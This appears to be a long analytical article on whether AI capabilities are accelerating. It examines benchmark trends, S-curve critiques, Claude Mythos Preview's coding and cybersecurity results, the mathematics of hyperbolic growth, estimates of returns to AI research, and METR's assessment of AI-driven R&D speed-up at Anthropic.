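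The length of GPT-4's lead fits these estimates. If rivals stay on the old trend, a model a year ahead of it should lead for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led the ECI for about that long, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks.

By contrast, the ECI shows no jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The September version leaves out models from before 2023, but in the December 2025 version GPT-4 scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5, which came out a year earlier. The trend at the time predicted a gain of 8.3 points. However, the interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122, which is wide enough to allow a jump equal to more than a year of progress.

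OpenAI's o1 is easier to measure. It scores 142.7 in the September 2026 data. The best non-reasoning model of December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash, came out six days earlier and scores 135.2. The 7.5-point gap equals a year and a quarter of progress at 6 points a year, but only eight months at the 11 points a year that non-reasoning models gained between early 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Measure | Jump, in years at the earlier rate |
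|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Time horizon | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Time horizon | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| o1 (December 2024) | ECI | 0.7 to 1.25 |

All of these are far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

The change of slope has mattered more than the jump. In September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was about nine months ahead of its line for non-reasoning models. If the non-reasoning line had continued to rise 6 points a year, that lead would have grown to nearly three years by June 2026. If it had instead risen 11 points a year from GPT-4.5 onwards, Claude Fable 5 would be about one year ahead of it.

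### Why progress sped up

Epoch AI points out that, within a few months of each other, developers increased their use of reinforcement learning, models were allowed more computing power for each answer, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning. These changes depend on one another, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make use of a long chain of reasoning, and each extra step requires more computing power.

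Reinforcement learning is consistent with the clearest accelerations, which are in mathematics and programming, where it works best. But models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning have also progressed faster, and reinforcement learning would have to explain that too. Developers may have used more of it on those models as well, or they may have had better training data, which Epoch AI suspects is behind the most recent gains. Public data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

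The index gives some idea of how much the computing power spent on each answer contributes. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which use more of it:

| Model | Standard version | Pro version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 |

The standard versions improved by about 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's line uses whichever model holds the record, and the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which use more computing power per answer, all held it. Measured from standard GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the rate is between 16 and 17 points a year. The extra computing power therefore accounts for a noticeable part of the recent slope, but most of the progress remains without it.

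There is also a reason to think that the faster pace can't last. When reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute, developers could multiply it at little cost. Suppose that pre-training costs 100 units:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

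The first two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute together only double total training compute. The third increases the total by more than a year's usual fivefold growth. If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from scaling reinforcement learning this way, they were partly due to a one-off catch-up in compute, and progress should slow once reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total.

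Estimates in the notes to Epoch AI's data suggest that developers were nearing this point by mid-2025. By these estimates, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pre-training for o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4. Yet the ECI rose as quickly in the ten months after GPT-5 as in the eleven months before it. Either developers still had room to expand reinforcement learning, or something else, such as better data or better training tasks, kept progress going. Users' budgets and patience similarly limit the computing power spent on each answer.

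### The case for an S-curve

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives the fullest argument that progress will level off. In its simplest model, the S-curve fit to METR's horizons described in the previous section, growth slows after a turning point on 6 June 2025. The data end with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025.

Their second model treats progress as the product of two technologies:

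horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" is the ability a model gets from pre-training and ordinary later training, and "reasoning" is the extra ability from learning to work through problems. The second factor applies only to reasoning models. Each follows its own S-curve, and c₁ and c₂ set their weights. The idea is that scaling drove rapid growth until base models began to level off, and that reasoning then kept the total rising. In the fitted model, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

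On this view, an exponential trend is a series of breakthroughs, each arriving in time to replace the last, and the trend will end if the next one is late. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible. They present their model as an equally plausible alternative that deserves attention because students, companies and governments are already acting on the exponential forecasts.

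The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. Ability grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each technology levels off, and hardly at all after the last turning point. For example, with two curves whose turning points are four time units apart, the product grows 49-fold, 30-fold, 12-fold, 4.7-fold and 1.8-fold over successive two-unit periods. The percentage growth of a logistic curve falls from the start, so a product of logistic curves can never steepen on a logarithmic axis. The simplified version therefore can't produce the shorter doubling times since 2023, but the fitted model can because it switches reasoning on in late 2024.

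Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had only 15 models, judged each curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and gave their two-part model more parameters than METR's line. They also acknowledge comparing the errors of curves fitted by different rules, and assuming without a test that the effects of the two technologies multiply. METR makes the more basic objection that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

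The simple S-curve failed quickly because measured horizons passed its ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which this one placed in June 2025. Horizons were around 100 minutes then, so the implied ceiling is a little over three hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours in December 2025, two months before the paper appeared. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its very wide interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

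The blogger Scott Alexander ranked the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The runners-up were official forecasts that predicted year after year that solar power would level off, and United Nations projections that repeatedly predicted that birth rates would stop falling. Alexander agrees that every exponential must eventually flatten, but a forecaster can't work out from that alone when it will happen. The airspeed record flattened after propellers, turbojets and ramjets had each reached their limits and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

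Alexander would prefer a forecast based on causes, such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. For someone who knows nothing about the causes, he recommends Lindy's Law, which holds that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

T / (T + s)

Alexander dates the current era to 2019, so T, the trend's age so far, is seven years. Under this default rule, the trend has a one-half chance of lasting another seven years and a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, of ending within two. Alexander argues that anyone who is sure AI will level off before some worrying point should either offer a model of the causes or explain why the default is wrong.

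A forecast based on Lindy's Law depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander describes T as the time since the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI's tests put the last change in 2024. With T at two years, the law implies a one-half chance of another change within the next two years, and that change could make progress faster or slower. Lindy's Law therefore supports the faster pace since 2024 much less than it supports AI progress in general.

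The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview refuted the simple S-curve, but they came too early to test the two-part model, which departs from METR's trend only in the second half of 2026. METR's tasks can't show whether the two-part model is right either, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The best scores on the Remote Labor Index and on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup both rose steeply in the second half of 2026, which doesn't look like a plateau. Neither test measures time horizons, but if reasoning ability had levelled off in June, it should have shown up in both.

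### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, to help them secure their software. Many people took it as a sign that progress had accelerated again. The size of its lead over the earlier trend depends on the measure:

| Measure | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| ECI, estimated | 1–2 |
| Anthropic's own version of the index | 5–7 |
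| Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests | 7 (90% interval 3–13) |

The first two rows come from *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public benchmark results from May. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so the analysis applied Epoch AI's method to the results Anthropic had released and got 160.4. Replacing a flawed coding test with a better one and adding a few missing tests raised the estimate to 161.5. Epoch AI's September trend line is at 159.5 for that date. The lead over the trend is so small that a difference in dating could explain it, because the analysis dates Mythos Preview from its announcement and other models from their general release.

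Anthropic's version of the index makes the jump look larger for two reasons. First, it shows only Claude models, which had been behind OpenAI's. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam argues that Mythos Preview broke the trend for Claude models by catching up and narrowly taking the lead, and that the field as a whole did not accelerate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disputes that this comparison means much. Second, the index probably includes more programming tests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms that Claude models do better on such tests than their general scores predict, so an index with more of them would favour a new Claude model.

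Some of the coding results are suspect. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, about ten months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, often because its tests rejected correct fixes. A model that solved only the sound problems would score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. Memorised solutions are a likely explanation, though Anthropic says memorisation is not the main cause of the improvement.

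In cybersecurity the jump seems real. *How good is Mythos?* found a lead of less than a month on the tests available in May, but a month later Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the lead at seven months. By then researchers had published harder tests, while scores on many of the older ones were close to the maximum. Some of the earlier results had also come from an unfinished version of the model. The version that partners received completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack built by the UK AI Security Institute, in three of ten attempts. No other model had completed it.

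The large gain was in writing working attacks for known vulnerabilities. Evidence about finding new ones is harder to interpret. Twenty-one organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

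METR's estimate of about 16 hours or more also comes from a February or March version of Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's index describes the version launched in April, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. A conversion from that index predicts a horizon of about 40 hours for the April version, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. The time horizon therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview was a jump.

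Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's lead in programming. The lead could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Models might also be learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible, partly because he estimated that AI was helping researchers too little to explain the jump.

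Todd also looked at what customers pay. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This looks like an acceleration, but OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. A total can speed up simply because the faster company becomes a larger part of it. Suppose that one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold:

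| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6-fold |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7-fold |

The growth rate of the total rises even though neither company's does. The real figures were more extreme, since Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubted that this could last, because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so many customers. The price of renting AI chips had risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Either rising demand for AI work or a temporary shortage would produce such an increase.

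Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two major models also came out above the ECI trend. On the September data, GPT-5.5 Pro, released two weeks after Mythos Preview, was 1.6 points above the trend, or about six weeks ahead of it. Claude Fable 5, released in June, was half a point above, or about two weeks ahead. Both gaps are well within the normal scatter. Anthropic likewise judged that Claude Mythos 5, the successor it released in June, was on the expected trend in automated AI research and only modestly better than Mythos Preview in cybersecurity.

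## What a trend must do to reach a singularity

A trend reaches a mathematical singularity only if its growth rate keeps rising fast enough as its level rises. Even the faster progress since 2024 would never reach one if it stayed at a constant pace. Whether AI progress accelerates enough depends mainly on how much each generation of models speeds up research on the next.

### Growth that speeds itself up

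A simple equation for this kind of growth is

dx/dt = k · x^p

where x is the level reached, dx/dt is how fast it is rising, and k and p are constants. The growth rate is dx/dt divided by x, or k · x^(p − 1). If p is 1, the growth rate is the same at every level, which gives an exponential. If p is below 1, growth slows as the level rises. If p is above 1, growth speeds up, and x becomes infinite at

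T = 1 / (k · (p − 1) · x₀^(p − 1))

where x₀ is the starting level. The hyperbola C/(T − t) is the case where p is 2.

Doubling times show why the date is finite. Whenever p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. Suppose that the first takes seven months, METR's original figure for time horizons, and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

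7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

This requires a p of only about 1.15.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Length of latest doubling | Level | Exponential with seven-month doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 months | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 6.3 months | 4 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 28.7 | 4.6 months | 32 | 17 |
| 10 | 45.6 | 2.7 months | 1,024 | 91 |
| 20 | 61.5 | 4 weeks | 1 million | 440 |
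| 40 | 69.0 | 3.5 days | 1.1 trillion | 930 |

The equation treats growth as continuous, but AI development moves in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that these steps make a singularity much harder to reach. Ord uses "generation time" for the time an AI system takes to help build a better one, which then takes over the work. If generation times never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

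Suppose a new generation arrives every year and improves on the last by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The doubling time falls from a year to six months, then three months, then six weeks, but the level is still finite at the end of every year. For a singularity, the generation times themselves must shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly.

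Ord thinks generation time probably has a minimum. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The faster kinds of improvement would probably run out unless the slower ones kept up. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate from a human pace to a much faster exponential, then flatten. Even without a singularity, research running at ten times its usual speed would make a decade of progress in a year.

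### Why early data can't settle the question

A hyperbolic trend is hard to recognise until late. In the seven-month example, the accelerating curve is only 7% above the exponential after 13 months. By month 29 it is almost twice as high, but a forecaster who saw that data would choose a shorter doubling time for the exponential. An exponential that doubles every 5.7 months matches the accelerating curve at the start and at month 29, and stays within about 26% of it in between. The intervals around METR's estimates are much wider than that. Yet by month 60, the accelerating curve is about 250 times as high as the 5.7-month exponential.

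A rising growth rate isn't enough to produce a singularity either. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, but never becomes infinite. Whether a trend becomes infinite depends on its growth rate at levels nobody has reached yet, so no finite set of measurements can prove that a singularity is coming. This applies to the benchmark data too. Epoch AI tested a hyperbola and other curves on that data and found clearer evidence of an acceleration than of its shape.

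### Two forecasts from history

The most famous hyperbolic forecast put the singularity in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of 5.5 years either way.

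Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster's team proposed that human growth rates instead rise with population size, because people communicate and a larger population can cooperate better against hunger and other dangers. In the equation above, this gives a p of about 2. The formula typically came within 7% of the historical estimates. The team calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

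| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.1 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The population stayed above the curve for decades, and Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 paper about the formula "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the population's growth rate had peaked in the late 1960s, while the formula required it to keep rising. Someone watching growth rates could have seen the forecast failing long before it showed in the population total.

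The forecast failed because people used their greater wealth to have fewer children instead of more, even though technology kept improving and food supplies grew. Von Foerster's team had expected that holding families to just over two children would take a deliberate control system, which they called a "peoplo-stat", but average family size fell close to that level without one.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a similar model to world economic output over many millennia. The model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible dates for an explosion in output. The technical paper, Roodman (2026), reports that most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Under the fitted model, an explosion is "all but inevitable", with a median date of 2047.

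Roodman does not treat this as a straightforward forecast. He contrasts it with the steadier growth of the last two centuries and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than that record suggests. Estimates of ancient output are also very rough, and a few long periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last, could have produced much the same history.

For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a richer world could buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them.

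### Returns to research effort

AI research has a smaller version of this loop, which could run even on a fixed number of chips. If better software makes AI systems twice as efficient to run, the same chips can do twice as much research. But new ideas may become harder to find. The balance between these effects depends on r, the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

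Suppose that AI systems do all the research and r is 1. Doubling the software's performance then requires as much research as everyone has done so far, so each doubling needs twice as much work as the last. The AI systems also work twice as fast after each doubling, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling needs only 1.41 times as much work as the last, so it takes 29% less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work as the last, so it takes twice as long.

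| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time to infinity if the first takes seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | Never |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never |
| 1 | Same length | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 64 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 24 months |
| 3.5 | 39% shorter | 18 months |

Growth therefore accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress would slow down even if AI systems did all the research, so an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described is not guaranteed.

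Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises, and λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, I is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). This rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which again means r is above 1.

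### Estimates of r

| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |

These estimates come from Erdil and colleagues. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints, and a SAT solver checks whether a logical formula can be true. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

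The best data are on Stockfish, a chess program whose developers publish frequent performance ratings and daily counts of the tests they run. Even there, the estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Dividing the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55% a year) by that of its testing (23% a year) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the figure from the full statistical model. That division assumes both growth rates are steady, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions.

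The other four estimates rest on much less evidence. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency improvement, and they measured research effort by counting paper authors. They took the rate for SAT solvers, a doubling every two years, from a paper that said algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Counting authors also leaves out the growing computing power that researchers used for experiments. If that computing power caused part of the progress, the true returns to human effort were lower than estimated.

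Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that the returns could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate once AI does the research. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. According to the follow-up, both papers rely heavily on the Epoch AI researchers' estimates, so agreement between the two groups is not independent confirmation.

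In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the returns for AI directly. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which gives an r of 1, the threshold. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. With the same growth in inputs, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 2.1-fold annual gain would give an r of about 0.7, and Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain would give 2.1.

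The paper also estimates how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. It finds that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 0.065 points. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if that increase in score makes research at least 1% more productive, which is equivalent to about 15% per index point. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point currently raises research productivity by roughly 9%, and that this figure is rising.

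At these central values, the loop is about 60% as strong as it would need to be. An r of 2.1 would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough, while an r of 0.7 would raise the threshold to about 22%. The uncertainty in past algorithmic progress alone could therefore change whether the loop is strong enough.

### Objections and replies

Critics argue that ideas will become too hard to find. r partly accounts for this, because it measures how much extra effort each past improvement took, but it can't reveal a limit that nobody has come close to. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double its efficiency only once more. If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, the rest will soon use most of the compute, and the result will be a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose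 that two parts each use half the compute and AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing. Total efficiency roughly doubles, but it can't improve much further until someone improves the other part.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects friction to grow. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding more agents and computing power to a problem produces more repetition and loss. He borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In the Jones equation, repetition would mean a low λ and the complexity brake a high β. Both would lower r, but Lambert doesn't establish by how much.

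The shortage of compute for experiments is a more specific problem. A million AI researchers with the same chips as before could not run a million times as many large tests. Suppose that research output depends equally on labour and experiments, so that multiplying labour by 100 while the number of experiments stays fixed multiplies output only by ten. Then r must be above 2 for progress to accelerate. Of the five software fields above, only SAT solvers have a central estimate that high.

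Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments and training runs. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the software improves, the threshold returns to 1. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether researchers can learn what they need from smaller experiments. Gundlach found that the most important past improvements saved more compute at larger scales, which is evidence that they can't, because small experiments could miss such improvements. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

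Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the work infinitely fast and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. The limit disappears only if AI also takes over the remaining tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough.

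Their model also includes a feedback loop that an estimate of r for software leaves out. Better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and research. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. An r below 1 would therefore not rule out an explosion, although this wider loop would depend on factories and power plants as well as software.

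In September 2026, Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion that the self-improvement loop is far too weak for a runaway explosion. He estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. Part of his evidence is the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on OpenAI's internal research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none on its own.

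These figures are good evidence that AI could not take over the research in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen if it did, because they don't measure r. AI can also strengthen the loop by helping people, without completing whole projects alone. Cunningham and colleagues' central values imply the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger, far less than Naam's factor of five to ten. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and says forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

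Two METR researchers on Cunningham's team take a less definite position in a research note (METR, 2026). They list shortages of data, compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If such a loop were already transforming the economy, ordinary economic statistics should show signs of it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which defines the singularity as a large and lasting acceleration of economic growth. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six of Nordhaus's tests:

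| Expected as a singularity approaches | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing |
| Nearly all income goes to owners of capital | Their share was rising, but would take about 100 years to get there |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices outside computing were falling slowly |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | It was falling slightly relative to output |
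| Information technology makes up most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take over 100 years |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing |

Two tests pointed towards a singularity and four pointed away from it. Nordhaus concluded that one was unlikely before 2100.

The tests are better at showing that an economic singularity had not begun than at predicting when one might. The estimates of a century or more assume that the two rising shares keep rising at their past pace, but they would rise faster as a singularity approached. The data also predate today's AI models, but more recent evidence shows little effect of AI on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

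AI research could also speed up well before the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Models might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, while a lack of suitable training data limits their broader abilities. Nordhaus's tests would not detect such an acceleration.

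### The infinite time horizon in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* came with a forecast of when AI would surpass the best human programmers. One version extends METR's time horizon by assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. This is the curve from the seven-month example with a different starting pace. Whatever the starting pace, the time horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. The forecasters gave this curve substantial weight but also considered ordinary exponential growth.

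In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, argued in a long critique of the forecast that neither the data nor the theory justified the accelerating curve, and that the curve largely determined the result. With a first doubling of seven months, a model that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches one month of working time (167 hours) after 44 months, and one that starts at one second gets there after 61 months. A starting point 900 times lower thus delays the result by only 17 months, compared with almost six years on an exponential, so even a large error about what today's models can do changes the forecast relatively little.

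The forecasters accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised their model, but defended the possibility of accelerating growth. They argued that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon can't stay on an exponential forever. They also suggested that moving from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will eventually steepen, but it doesn't show that it has begun to, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2% or 30%.

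Benchmarks have stayed fairly close to the scenario. According to Naam, it implied an 80% time horizon of about 11 hours by July 2026. Converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September. On that measure, AI was about two months behind the scenario. But METR's tasks can't confirm such long horizons, and an ordinary exponential could have produced similar figures.

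An infinite time horizon would also mean much less than infinite intelligence. Ord compares the measure to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. An AI with an infinite horizon would do every task of the kind METR tests with perfect reliability, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Because the horizon measures how long tasks take people, it could become infinite without AI building its successors any faster.

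## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Benchmark scores don't show how much of a model's improvement came from people and how much from AI. Most frontier research happens inside AI companies, so the best evidence has to come from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed evidence so far, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI is probably the main reason. But models did badly when researchers asked them to do AI research on their own. Both findings can be true if AI mostly helps people work faster, but they lead to very different forecasts.

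### METR's study of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the study. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined training compute, staff numbers, records of AI use and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

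The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that growth on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to findings quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

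The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the early scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI, as Naam argued about Claude Mythos Preview.

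### Why the unreleased models matter

With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace. thezvi considers this a valid reading of the public data but thinks the unreleased models rule it out. A simple calculation shows why they matter so much. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of the earlier trend in April 2026. A single jump would have kept later models at that distance, while progress at 1.9 times the old rate would have widened the lead by 0.9 months every month from October 2025:

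| Date | Lead after a single jump | Lead at 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5–7 months | 5 months |
| July 2026 | 5–7 months | 8 months |
| October 2026 | 5–7 months | 11 months |

In April the two explanations predicted almost the same lead. Their predictions differed clearly only in the second half of the year, when Anthropic's strongest models were unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training the models codenamed Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

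Anthropic had not finished any of these three models by June 2026, which also helps explain why the pace on Epoch AI's public index stayed roughly constant up to Claude Fable 5 that month.

The unreleased models may provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The forum user dprkay, who redrew METR's chart in several ways, points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models. Their scores differ from those of the public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate of 29 points a year. dprkay infers that each pair came from the same pre-training run. dprkay also finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well, while a jump with no change of slope does not.

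### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress has doubled in speed, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). The same share gives about 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range for the overall speedup and 2.4 times at the high end.

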